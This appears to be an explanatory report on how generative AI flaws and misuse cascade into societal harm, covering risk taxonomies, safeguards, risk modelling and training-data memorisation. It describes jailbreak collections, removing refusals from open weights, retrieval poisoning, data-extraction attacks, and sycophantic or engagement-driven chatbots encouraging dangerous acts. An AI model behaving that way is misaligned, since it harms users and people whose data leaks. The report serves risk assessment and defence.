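# Cascading risks: how technical flaws and deliberate misuse of generative AI produce societal-level harms

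## What the three kinds of risk are and how they overlap

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code from patterns in a very large body of existing material. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can fail in fairly ordinary ways, for example by disclosing somebody's private details, explaining something hazardous to the wrong person, or giving harmful advice to a user in distress. People can also provoke such failures on purpose, or commit crimes with a system that is working properly. A cascade is a sequence in which one failure makes the next more likely or more harmful, and the damage can reach people who never used the system.

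Official documents tend to sort the risks into three kinds. A technical flaw is a fault in a model, or in the product around it, that can cause harm without anyone intending it. Misuse is deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. Societal harm falls on many people at once, or on institutions and systems that many people depend on. These categories are useful for dividing up work, but a single event can belong to all three, and a cascade usually does.

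### How developers build and guard a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. The model learns through these adjustments, without anyone entering facts or rules by hand. What it learns is spread across the weights, so a developer cannot find somebody's phone number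 in a file and delete it.

This design leads to two familiar flaws, both covered in the generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Text that resembles the training data is not always true, so models produce false statements in a confident tone, which NIST calls confabulation. Models can also reproduce some specific training text, which is called memorisation, and this can happen even with data that appeared in only a few training samples.

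Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at little besides continuing text. In post-training, developers refine the model using worked examples and feedback from human raters, who score its answers. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers then build the model into a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other software. This distinction matters for leaks because a system can expose data from a connected file or chat log that was never in the model's training data.

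In refusal training, which is part of post-training, developers reward the model for declining harmful requests and train it to resist prompts that have previously fooled it. The trained model usually refuses harmful requests, but not always. Raters' approval is an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and training on it can produce sycophancy, where a model flatters users or goes along with their mistakes. New attacks also keep appearing. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowdsourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' policies.

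A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and flags or blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can catch harmful answers that refusal training failed to prevent. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against both accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and remain open to some attacks. Developers can also monitor what a user does across conversations and cut off anyone who shows signs of malicious use. Some misuse is hard to detect this way, and enforcement sometimes affects legitimate safety researchers. Monitoring may also identify a malicious user only after they have received a harmful answer.

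Developers increasingly combine these measures, hoping that one will work where another fails. This approach depends on the developer running the system. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, train away its refusals, and run it without a classifier or account monitoring. The developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

### Uplift and dual use

How much a failed safeguard matters depends on what the person could have done without the AI. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other resources available to them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring it by comparing three conditions: people with web search and their usual tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The first group needs web search because almost any chatbot would look dangerous when compared with people who have no tools. Testing the AI alone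 shows whether the person contributed anything or the model produced a nearly complete solution from the start.

The same result can sound large or small depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. Suppose 2 people in 100 finish a task with web search alone, and 3 in 100 finish it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is a factor of 1.5, or one percentage point. If the numbers were 40 and 60, the factor would still be 1.5, but 20 more people in every 100 would succeed. We can therefore infer little from a ratio about how many more people could do harm unless we also know the baseline.

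According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers on human performance use "uplift" for any measurable gain. Safety researchers ask in particular whether the gain creates or amplifies a risk. Some developers have written uplift into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy whose threshold is "material uplift", beyond publicly available research or tools, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. The evaluation criticizes the policy for not defining how much uplift counts as material, which leaves the company to decide when its own threshold applies.

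Dual use means that something can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. A student, a health official and an attacker might use identical words to ask about gaps in a country's defences against biological attack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a capability as neutral in itself and risky only through somebody's intentions and actions. This reasonably describes much misuse, but it fits badly where nobody has a bad intention, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a person who trusted it.

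### The twelve risks in NIST's profile

NIST published its final generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. In footnote 5, NIST suggests that organisations could sort them into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks.

| Risk | What it covers | Group in footnote 5 |
|---|---|---|
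| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | Confident but false output that misleads users | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, hateful material, and recommendations of self-harm or illegal acts | Technical |
| Data privacy | Leakage, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal and other sensitive data | All three |
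| Environmental impacts | Effects of the heavy computing that models need | Ecosystem |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance across groups and languages, overly uniform output | Technical |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI, unwarranted aversion to it, emotional entanglement with it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of false or misleading content | Misuse |
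| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | Ecosystem |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted data and components from other suppliers | Technical |

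NIST wrote the profile for voluntary use and limited it to risks for which evidence already existed, leaving out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. It is a fair inventory of what people knew in mid-2024, but it has aged. For instance, its finding that language models gave minimal help with biological threats beyond what a search engine offers describes 2024 systems. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates human studies whose results range from no evidence of uplift to a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy.

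Politics may also change the list. The parent document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction applies to the framework, not the profile, but the profile's entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts concern much the same subjects. In 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the generative AI profile as current guidance.

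### What the grouping hides

The grouping in footnote 5 is rough and seems hasty. In an April 2024 draft, NIST asked the public whether to sort the twelve risks into these groups at all. That draft called one risk "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations". The final text widened the risk to include hateful content and renamed it, but the footnote keeps the old name. The draft also counted "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans" as part of human-AI configuration. The final definition drops those words and refers to over-reliance and emotional entanglement, which are hardly misuse, but the footnote still lists the risk under misuse. The grouping most likely reflects the older definition.

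A deeper problem is that each heading classifies risks by a different criterion. "Technical" refers to where a harm comes from, "misuse" to somebody's intention, and "ecosystem" to how far the effects reach. NIST itself treats the source of a risk and its scope as separate dimensions shortly before the footnote. Every event has both a source and a scope, and many also involve an intention, so most serious events will fit more than one heading.

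Data privacy is the only risk that the footnote places in all three groups. The footnote does not explain why, but the profile's section on privacy gives reasons. A model can unintentionally reproduce memorised personal data or correctly infer a sensitive fact from scattered sources, which are technical faults. Attackers can also extract such data deliberately, and criminals can use it for extortion, which is misuse. Because most developers do not disclose their training sources, people cannot easily learn whether their data went into a model, or object, and this is a problem of the whole ecosystem. Listing privacy in all three groups is therefore right, but it makes the problems look separate when they may be successive stages of one leak.

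Putting CBRN information under misuse also makes sense. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, and a weapon requires someone who wants one and has the expertise, materials and equipment to build it. But that person gets an answer only if the model has the knowledge and its safeguards fail, and the misuse label draws attention away from both conditions. NIST acknowledges elsewhere in the profile that output restrictions can fail when a prompt is novel or less explicit, and it names CBRN information, data privacy, information security and abusive content as areas where this weakness matters. The footnote lists three of those four under misuse alone. A company that took the grouping literally could give those three to its fraud and abuse team and never ask its engineers about the weakness they share. The label also leaves out the scale of the outcome, since a successful CBRN attack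 would plainly be a societal harm.

The technical label fits the most troubling kind of dangerous recommendation, in which a chatbot encourages self-harm in a person who confides in it during a crisis, though nobody involved meant any harm. But NIST's category also includes threats and incitement, which a user may request on purpose. Dangerous recommendations can also result from a business decision rather than a fault. According to Bengio and colleagues, several studies have found that AI products optimised for user engagement, including some companion apps, can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. A companion app that agrees with everything its user says may be doing what its developer rewarded it for.

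### The international report's version

The scheme in the 2026 international report resembles NIST's because NIST derived its footnote partly from an interim report in the same series. The 2026 report, by Bengio and colleagues, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable output and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks cover disruption of labour markets and threats to human autonomy.

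The international scheme is more explicit about the limits of its categories, which are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and a risk may cut across several of them. Its treatment of harmful advice, for example, spans all three categories. Misleading advice appears under malfunctions, the unintended effects of engagement-driven products appear in the chapter on manipulation, which belongs to misuse, and companion apps appear under human autonomy, which is a systemic risk.

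The two documents agree least about the third group. NIST's footnote lists privacy, the environment and intellectual property, while the international report lists jobs and autonomy. The lists share no item partly because the report's 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops privacy, bias, environmental impacts and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Privacy, the one risk that NIST places in every group, therefore has no chapter of its own in the newer edition. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most powerful models. Help with a biological weapon could count as systemic under that definition, although the international report classes it as misuse.

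The international scheme is better at classifying harms by how they come about, which is more useful for a cascade because the mechanism changes from one step to the next.

### One leak in all three groups

Suppose a city runs a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits. A resident asks about renewals, and the reply includes a neighbour's home address and a note that the neighbour's permit is about to expire. The chatbot was able to search a folder of letters it should not have had access to. This technical flaw is in the system around the model rather than in the model's training.

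The resident posts the odd reply online as a joke, and a fraudster sees it. The fraudster has another chatbot draft a polite reminder in the style of a city office, adds false payment details, and sends it to the neighbour, who pays. This is misuse, but refusal training would probably not have prevented it, because a request to draft a parking fee reminder looks harmless. The address alone gave the fraudster little uplift if it was already in a public directory. The fraudster benefited from the connection between the address and a payment the neighbour was expecting to make.

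After a local newspaper reports the story, residents begin to ignore real letters from the city, and fees go unpaid. People who used to renew online queue at the counter instead, so even someone who has never owned a car waits an hour to register a birth. The harm is now societal on a small scale, although the leak exposed only one address and the fraud had only one victim.

The city's privacy officer would record a data breach, the police a fraud, and the finance department a drop in payments. Each record would be accurate, but none would show how the events connect. The events could also have happened in a different order, with a fraudster coaxing the address out of the chatbot so that misuse triggered the leak. The sequence could have ended early if a filter had removed the address from the reply, or if the neighbour had telephoned the city before paying. The full sequence is less likely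 than the first leak, by an amount that depends on how much each step raises the odds of the next.

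## How one failure leads to the next

In the parking-permit example, the fraudster used the leaked address, and residents stopped trusting the city's letters because the fraud had succeeded. Those events form a series, in which each step happens only if the one before it does. Failures can also share a common cause, when a single fault sets off several at once, or form a feedback loop, when the outcome of a failure makes the same failure more likely to happen again. Real cascades often mix the three, but separating them is useful because a safeguard that would end a series may do little about a common cause.

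### Series, common causes and feedback loops

A series of steps is the most reassuring structure, because each extra step is another chance for the harm to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines routes to the most extreme outcomes and treats four questions separately: what goes wrong first, how the damage spreads, why no safeguard stops it, and why people cannot recover afterwards. Answering one does not answer the others. Separating these questions is also useful for much smaller harms. For example, showing that a chatbot will answer a dangerous question is evidence only about what goes wrong first.

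Combining safeguards helps much less when they share a weakness. Suppose that refusal training and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, a harmful request gets past both about one time in a hundred. But a developer may have built both from similar examples, so that the same unusual wording defeats both. If half of each safeguard's misses come from such a shared weakness, a harmful request gets past both slightly more than 5% of the time, over five times as often. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this. Similarly, when many organisations rely on the same model, a flaw in it can cause failures at all of them at once.

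In a feedback loop, the size of the harm depends mainly on how strongly each event feeds the next. Suppose the proceeds of one successful fraud pay for enough new attempts to produce r further successes on average. One initial fraud then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … frauds, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until something stops it, such as a police operation or a shortage of victims. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the total by only about a tenth. Feedback loops can also help defenders, as when a bank learns from one fraud how to block the next.

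### What accident and disaster research adds

The best-known account of why such sequences surprise the people who run a system is *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which grew out of work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow singled out two properties. The first is complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one step follows the next so quickly that there is little time to notice a fault and intervene. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that small, ordinary failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, and that extra safety devices can make this worse by adding interactions.

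Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley answered that some organisations of this kind, including aircraft carriers, run for long periods with very few serious accidents. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so this dispute is hard to settle. Coupling is still useful to look for in an AI product. A clerk who reads a chatbot's draft before sending it has time to catch a mistake, but there may be no time if an AI agent can send payments by itself.

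In *What are Cascading Disasters?*, disaster researchers Alexander and Pescaroli (2019) accept the common picture of a cascade as a line of falling dominoes as a simple analogy, but consider it badly incomplete. Their main example is the disaster that struck northeast Japan in March 2011. By their figures, the earthquake killed about 100 people, the tsunami it caused killed at least 19,360, and the clean-up after the release of radiation at Fukushima could take up to half a century. A domino passes on only roughly the push it received, so the analogy doesn't explain why the later effects were so much larger.

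Alexander and Pescaroli explain cascades in terms of vulnerability. The original event is a trigger, and the damage depends on existing weaknesses. Where several weaknesses overlap, they create "escalation points", from which secondary effects can spread with more force than the original event. Hospitals in the United Kingdom, for instance, must have generators and 11 days' supply of diesel in case the power fails, but few test their generators adequately and many maintain them poorly. A power cut that should be only an inconvenience could therefore become an emergency. For AI, this means that the size of a technical flaw is a poor guide to the harm that may follow. A single leaked address, for example, is a trivial flaw unless it reaches someone who is expecting a bill.

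Alexander and Pescaroli also distinguish cascading impacts from compound risks, which include events that merely coincide, such as an earthquake during a spell of intense cold. A data leak and a fraud in the same week are not a cascade unless the leak made the fraud more likely or more harmful. Under their stricter 2015 definition, quoted on Fraunhofer's *Cascading Disasters* page, the secondary events tend to be at least as serious as the original one. Many AI incidents would not meet that standard, though they have the same structure on a smaller scale.

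The harm may also begin well before anybody misuses a system or any system malfunctions. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step in a causal chain. They proposed a third perspective, structure, meaning how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. One example in GovAI's summary of the paper is nuclear deterrence, which AI could destabilise. A government that came to believe AI could locate its hidden missiles might feel pressure to fire them early in a crisis, even if every system worked as intended and nobody broke a law.

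Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to a loss, from the loss itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, argues that risk depends on how the whole system fits together, so defences belong at the points in the system where they will have the most effect, which may be far from the model. The system's structure is difficult to count because it is not an event, but it affects a calculation indirectly by changing how many people try something and how often each step succeeds.

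### Putting numbers on a series

The number of harmful events to expect from a series is

Expected events = attempts × P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps)

where P stands for probability. The word "given" matters a great deal, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100,000 people each ask a chatbot for help with a fraud. The safeguard lets 1% of the requests pass, and 20% of those get a usable answer. Of the people who get one, 5% act on it, and 10% of those who act succeed. On average, this produces one success (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10). If the requesters act independently, the chance of at least one successful fraud is about 63%.

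The 5% is the figure most likely to be wrong. The formula needs the share of people with a usable answer who act on it, but a developer can seldom follow those people afterwards. The developer may instead use an estimate for requesters in general, which could introduce error because requesters probably are not all alike.

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 requesters are determined. They persist, so each has a 50% chance of passing the safeguard and, if they get a usable answer, a 50% chance of acting on it. The averages across all requesters stay at 1% for passing and 5% for acting, so everyone else must be below average on both. The chances of getting a usable answer and of succeeding stay the same for everyone.

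| People remaining after each step | If everyone is alike | Determined 1% | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a request | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Pass the safeguard | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Get a usable answer | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Act on it | 10 | 50 | about 4.5 |
| Succeed | 1 | 5 | about 0.45 |

The total is now about 5.5 frauds instead of one, although neither average has changed. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. Here, the people most likely to pass are also the most likely to act. Determined people are 1% of those who ask but half of those who get a usable answer, so about 27% of the people with a usable answer act on it. The error was in the 5% input, since the formula also gives 5.5 with 27% in its place.

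Multiplying the averages will instead overstate the harm if most of the people who get past a safeguard are curious teenagers or safety researchers who would never defraud anyone.

### From a system's behaviour to harm in society

For decades, engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to break a possible disaster into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the landmark, which used event trees and fault trees on a large scale. An event tree starts with an initial failure and branches forward at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

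Such methods suit a reactor because engineers can list most of its parts and the ways they fail. Engineers have no such list for a general-purpose AI system, and much of the harm would happen outside the system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces a pathway with six elements: a feature of the system, the hazard it creates, the intermediate steps, the mechanisms that carry the risk between those steps, the final hazard, and the part of society that is harmed.

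In one example, a system can take in outside documents, which creates the hazard that somebody may plant a misleading one. The system adds the document to its store of knowledge, and the planted content spreads when the system later draws on it to answer a routine question. The system may then send sensitive data to an outsider, harming people's privacy.

The method's most original part is a catalogue of the mechanisms that carry risk from one step to the next. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate several of them with a system that makes biased diagnoses. Small errors add up over many patients. Other healthcare providers adopt similar systems and make the same errors, and medical practice gradually comes to rely on these systems. The final harm is a public health problem for vulnerable groups. Assessors trace such pathways both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, hoping that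 one direction will uncover what the other misses.

An assessor might estimate the likelihood of misuse by multiplying three probabilities: that the system has the dangerous capability, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Evidence can inform the estimate at any step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that figure partly supports an estimate of how likely somebody is to circumvent the safeguards. The assessor then places the whole scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, ranging from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and one of six severity bands.

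When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the method keeps the highest estimate, and the summary for each part of the system reports its riskiest scenario. This is sensible, but it makes the result closer to a cautious upper estimate than to a best guess. Wisakanto and colleagues also expect most estimates of how harm spreads through society to rest on structured expert judgement, because data are so scarce. These estimates distinguish their method from a test of the model, but they are also the least supported by measurement.

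### Where the numbers in recent models come from

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, quantified the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from a success. They estimated these values for a world without useful AI from law enforcement, government agency and security company data and from past cases. An expert reviewed each model.

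To estimate what AI changes, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to predict each factor for an attacker whose AI could solve test tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They did this for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. To cover more scenarios with less effort, Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts. They then estimated a range for the yearly damage with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value from each factor's range and multiplies the values together.

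AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for the rise. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but often gave much lower figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers. The human experts' estimates also varied most for quantities, as expected, since a probability cannot exceed 1 and a count of attackers has no such limit. This variation still means that much of the uncertainty is about who will attempt an attack rather than what the AI can do.

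Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, which in the fraud example would mean a pass rate of 100%. Their results therefore describe the harm that safeguards must prevent, not the losses to expect while safeguards partly work. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used a similar formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to compare ways of releasing a model. They began with an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other values themselves, including how much AI adds to the number of attacks and how much each form of restricted access reduces exposure. One success rate came from a test on a simulated company network, where Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an April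 2026 model, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs. Their central estimate is that public access to a model of that level would add about $68 billion of harm a year, not counting any help AI gives defenders.

Anterola and colleagues also allow for steps that a person can complete in more than one way. If any one of several routes is enough, the chance of success is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance of success, so an analyst who considers only one of them will underestimate the risk.

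The cyber and biological weapons models are less consistent in how they treat different kinds of attackers. The cyber model leaves out correlations between the stages of an attack. The biological weapons model defines each probability separately for novices, trained people and expert teams, because a team with the skill to complete one stage is more likely to complete the next. Separating the groups is the right way to fix the averaging error in the fraud example, but the biological model has less data than the cyber model, and the evidence was judged too thin to support a numerical threshold.

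Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found that the problem is general. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified", since an AI that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at others. Correcting this is laborious because a model with 10 inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. Feedback loops are even harder to model. Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that many modellers use, run only from cause to effect and cannot directly represent a loop. Most models also capture a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. The published numbers are therefore most informative about series, less so about common causes, and hardly at all about loops.

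### Whether the estimates are too uncertain to use

A sceptic can fairly object that nobody should act on such numbers when the event has never happened. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for catastrophic AI risks. Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If the probability of each of four steps could lie anywhere within a tenfold range, the highest possible product is 10,000 times the lowest. Even a measured probability may be very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten test runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that one risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, and warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

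Wisakanto and colleagues reply that even a rough probability well below 1% can justify precautions against a global catastrophe, because the harm would be so large. That is true, but the argument gives little help in choosing between two precautions when both probabilities are guesses, and it applies to almost any disaster someone can imagine.

A better reply is that comparing measures takes less information than estimating total damage. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same measures in the same order. In the fraud example, the number of requests to the chatbot is unknown, but it scales every estimate equally. If the chatbot received a million requests instead of 100,000, every estimate would rise tenfold, and a bank rule that halved the success rate of attempted frauds would still prevent twice as many frauds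 as a filter that cut the pass rate by a quarter.

In a pure series, an equal proportional cut at any step has the same effect, so it makes sense to target the step that somebody can reduce most with acceptable trade-offs. That step may have nothing to do with the AI. For example, a delay on payments to new recipients would also stop frauds that people planned without a chatbot.

Some conclusions about totals also hold even when the inputs contain large errors. If the baseline for cybercrime were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, Anterola and colleagues' estimate for public access would fall to about $14 billion, still far above the $1 billion reference point they took from a California law. Their conclusion about restricted access, by contrast, depends on the values they chose. Changing the baseline does not test their assumptions about what AI adds, however, even for public access.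 The California figure also refers to damage from a single incident, while their estimate is a yearly total made up largely of small crimes.

Rankings can also be wrong if the analyst misjudges the structure. Blocking one of two easy routes may achieve little, and a measure that looks minor in a series may matter a great deal in a loop. Even at a single step, averages can hide the difference between safeguards. In the fraud example with determined requesters, a developer could improve the filter to stop half of the determined people who currently get through, or half of the others who do. Either change would lower the overall pass rate from 1% to 0.75%, so a test that reported only that rate would score them equally, although the first would prevent 2.5 frauds and the second about 0.2.

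## Personal data that models memorise or infer

The city's chatbot in the parking-permit example found the neighbour's address in a folder it should not have had access to. A model can also disclose an address without access to a folder, because it memorised the address in training or can infer it from other facts.

Training adjusts a model's weights only to improve its predictions of the next token. For most text, the model improves by learning general patterns, such as grammar or the usual layout of a letter. But no general pattern predicts the digits of a particular person's phone number. If the number is in the training data, the model can predict it well only by memorising something specific to that passage, and each additional copy of the passage pushes the weights further towards memorising it.

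In practice, models will never output some of the text they have memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) therefore reserves the term "extractable memorisation" for text that meets two conditions. The model must give the text a higher probability than predictability alone would explain, judged against comparable text from outside the training data. Someone must also be almost certain to obtain the text within a realistic number of attempts. When Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B is tested on books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ can be good evidence that it memorised a passage, but nobody could make enough attempts to see that passage appear.

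Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering any of it. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, anyone who learns that your record was included knows that you were a patient. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) tested membership inference on small models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on medical text. Their test was right 59% of the time in English and 50% of the time in French, where it did no better than chance.

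### Size, repetition and context

This research largely began with *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names and contact details. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and the length of the matching text in the prompt. Each doubling of model size or number of copies adds roughly the same amount to the share of text that a model memorises.

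In newer tests, larger models reproduced more personal data. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested three older models trained on the same public collection of text. The model with 1.3 billion weights reproduced 4.6% of 3,000 phone numbers exactly, compared with 8.5% for the model with 2.7 billion and 16.5% for the model with 6 billion.

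The effect of context is less regular. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, longer excerpts raised the number of recovered Italian passages from about 8,000 to more than 13,000, but the number of English passages eventually fell. Many products add retrieved documents to a user's question. According to *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), these documents suppress some borderline passages and make others extractable, while a core of memorised text stays extractable with or without them. A company therefore can't rely on retrieved documents to hide what its model has memorised.

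Since 2025, researchers have reported more severe memorisation than early studies found, but have also shown that counts of short matches exaggerate it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a near-complete reconstruction of some copyrighted books from open-weight models. Cooper and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token passages that were not in its training data about 24% as often as passages that were, because short passages are often predictable.

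### Leakage in ordinary use

Most of these studies measured what a determined person can extract from a model. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often training text appears when nobody is trying to extract it. The study used three base models with fully public training data: Comma, DFM Decoder (Comma with further training, mostly in Danish) and OLMo 3. This allowed the researchers to check all 200,000 outputs against that data.

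They counted outputs that copied at least 50 tokens in a row, a length at which chance matches are rare. The ranges cover four pairings of a model and a training dataset.

| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| A deliberate extraction test | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

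To compare ordinary use with deliberate extraction, Barmina and colleagues calculate a propensity score:

Propensity = rate in ordinary use / (rate in ordinary use + rate under extraction)

A score of 0.5 means that both produce the same amount. The two kinds of sentences scored between 0.04 and 0.22. OLMo 3 without a prompt scored 0.82 (41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0)), so an extraction test alone would have badly underestimated how much this model reproduces.

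That result is less alarming than it looks, because few people run a base model with no prompt and most of what came out was boilerplate such as software licences, coding exercises and old newspaper notices. Some of it was not boilerplate, however. Without a prompt, 6.6% of Comma's outputs contained a long passage that occurs only once in its training data, compared with 5.1% under deliberate extraction.

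The low rates for everyday sentences are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about personal data. A phone number or street address is much shorter than 50 tokens, so this count would not include it. The sentences were also not real user prompts, and a question about a named person might produce more memorised text. Post-training could raise or lower the rates.

### The same data in another language

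Nazare and colleagues asked whether a model that learned a person's details from an English web page would also reveal them in French, Italian, Spanish or German. They tested Twitter handles, email addresses and phone numbers on seven models. To check that the models had not seen the translated pages, they searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no exact copies.

In another language, the multilingual models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, leaked up to 91% as many handles as in English, 69% as many email addresses and 29% as many phone numbers. For the three mainly English models, the highest figures were 45%, 17% and 4%. Changing the wording reduced leakage more than changing the language did. Paraphrasing the English text cut leakage of handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of its original level, and paraphrasing it in another language cut it to about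 a tenth.

Some of these "leaks" may be guesses. A handle often contains its owner's name, and names don't change in translation, so a model could sometimes produce the right handle without having memorised it. Nazare and colleagues did not run the same test on people outside the training data, which would have shown how often models guess correctly. Phone numbers are better evidence because nobody can guess one from a name. They also leak more than the paper suggests. The paper ranks handles first and phone numbers last by raw count, but it tested 9,005 handles and only 3,000 phone numbers. As a share of the items tested in English, phone numbers leaked more often than handles in six of the seven models.

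All seven models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. Even so, a developer who tests for leaks only in English will miss some.

### Identifying people from what they write

Models can infer personal information that was never in their training data. In 2025, for example, users found that ChatGPT could often work out where an ordinary photo of a bar or street corner was taken. Models can also work out who wrote an anonymous text.

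The best measurements of how well models can identify the writer of an anonymous text come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave each model a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a 2020 machine learning conference. Who wrote which review had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. When the model could choose from the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of the reviews rose to 76%.

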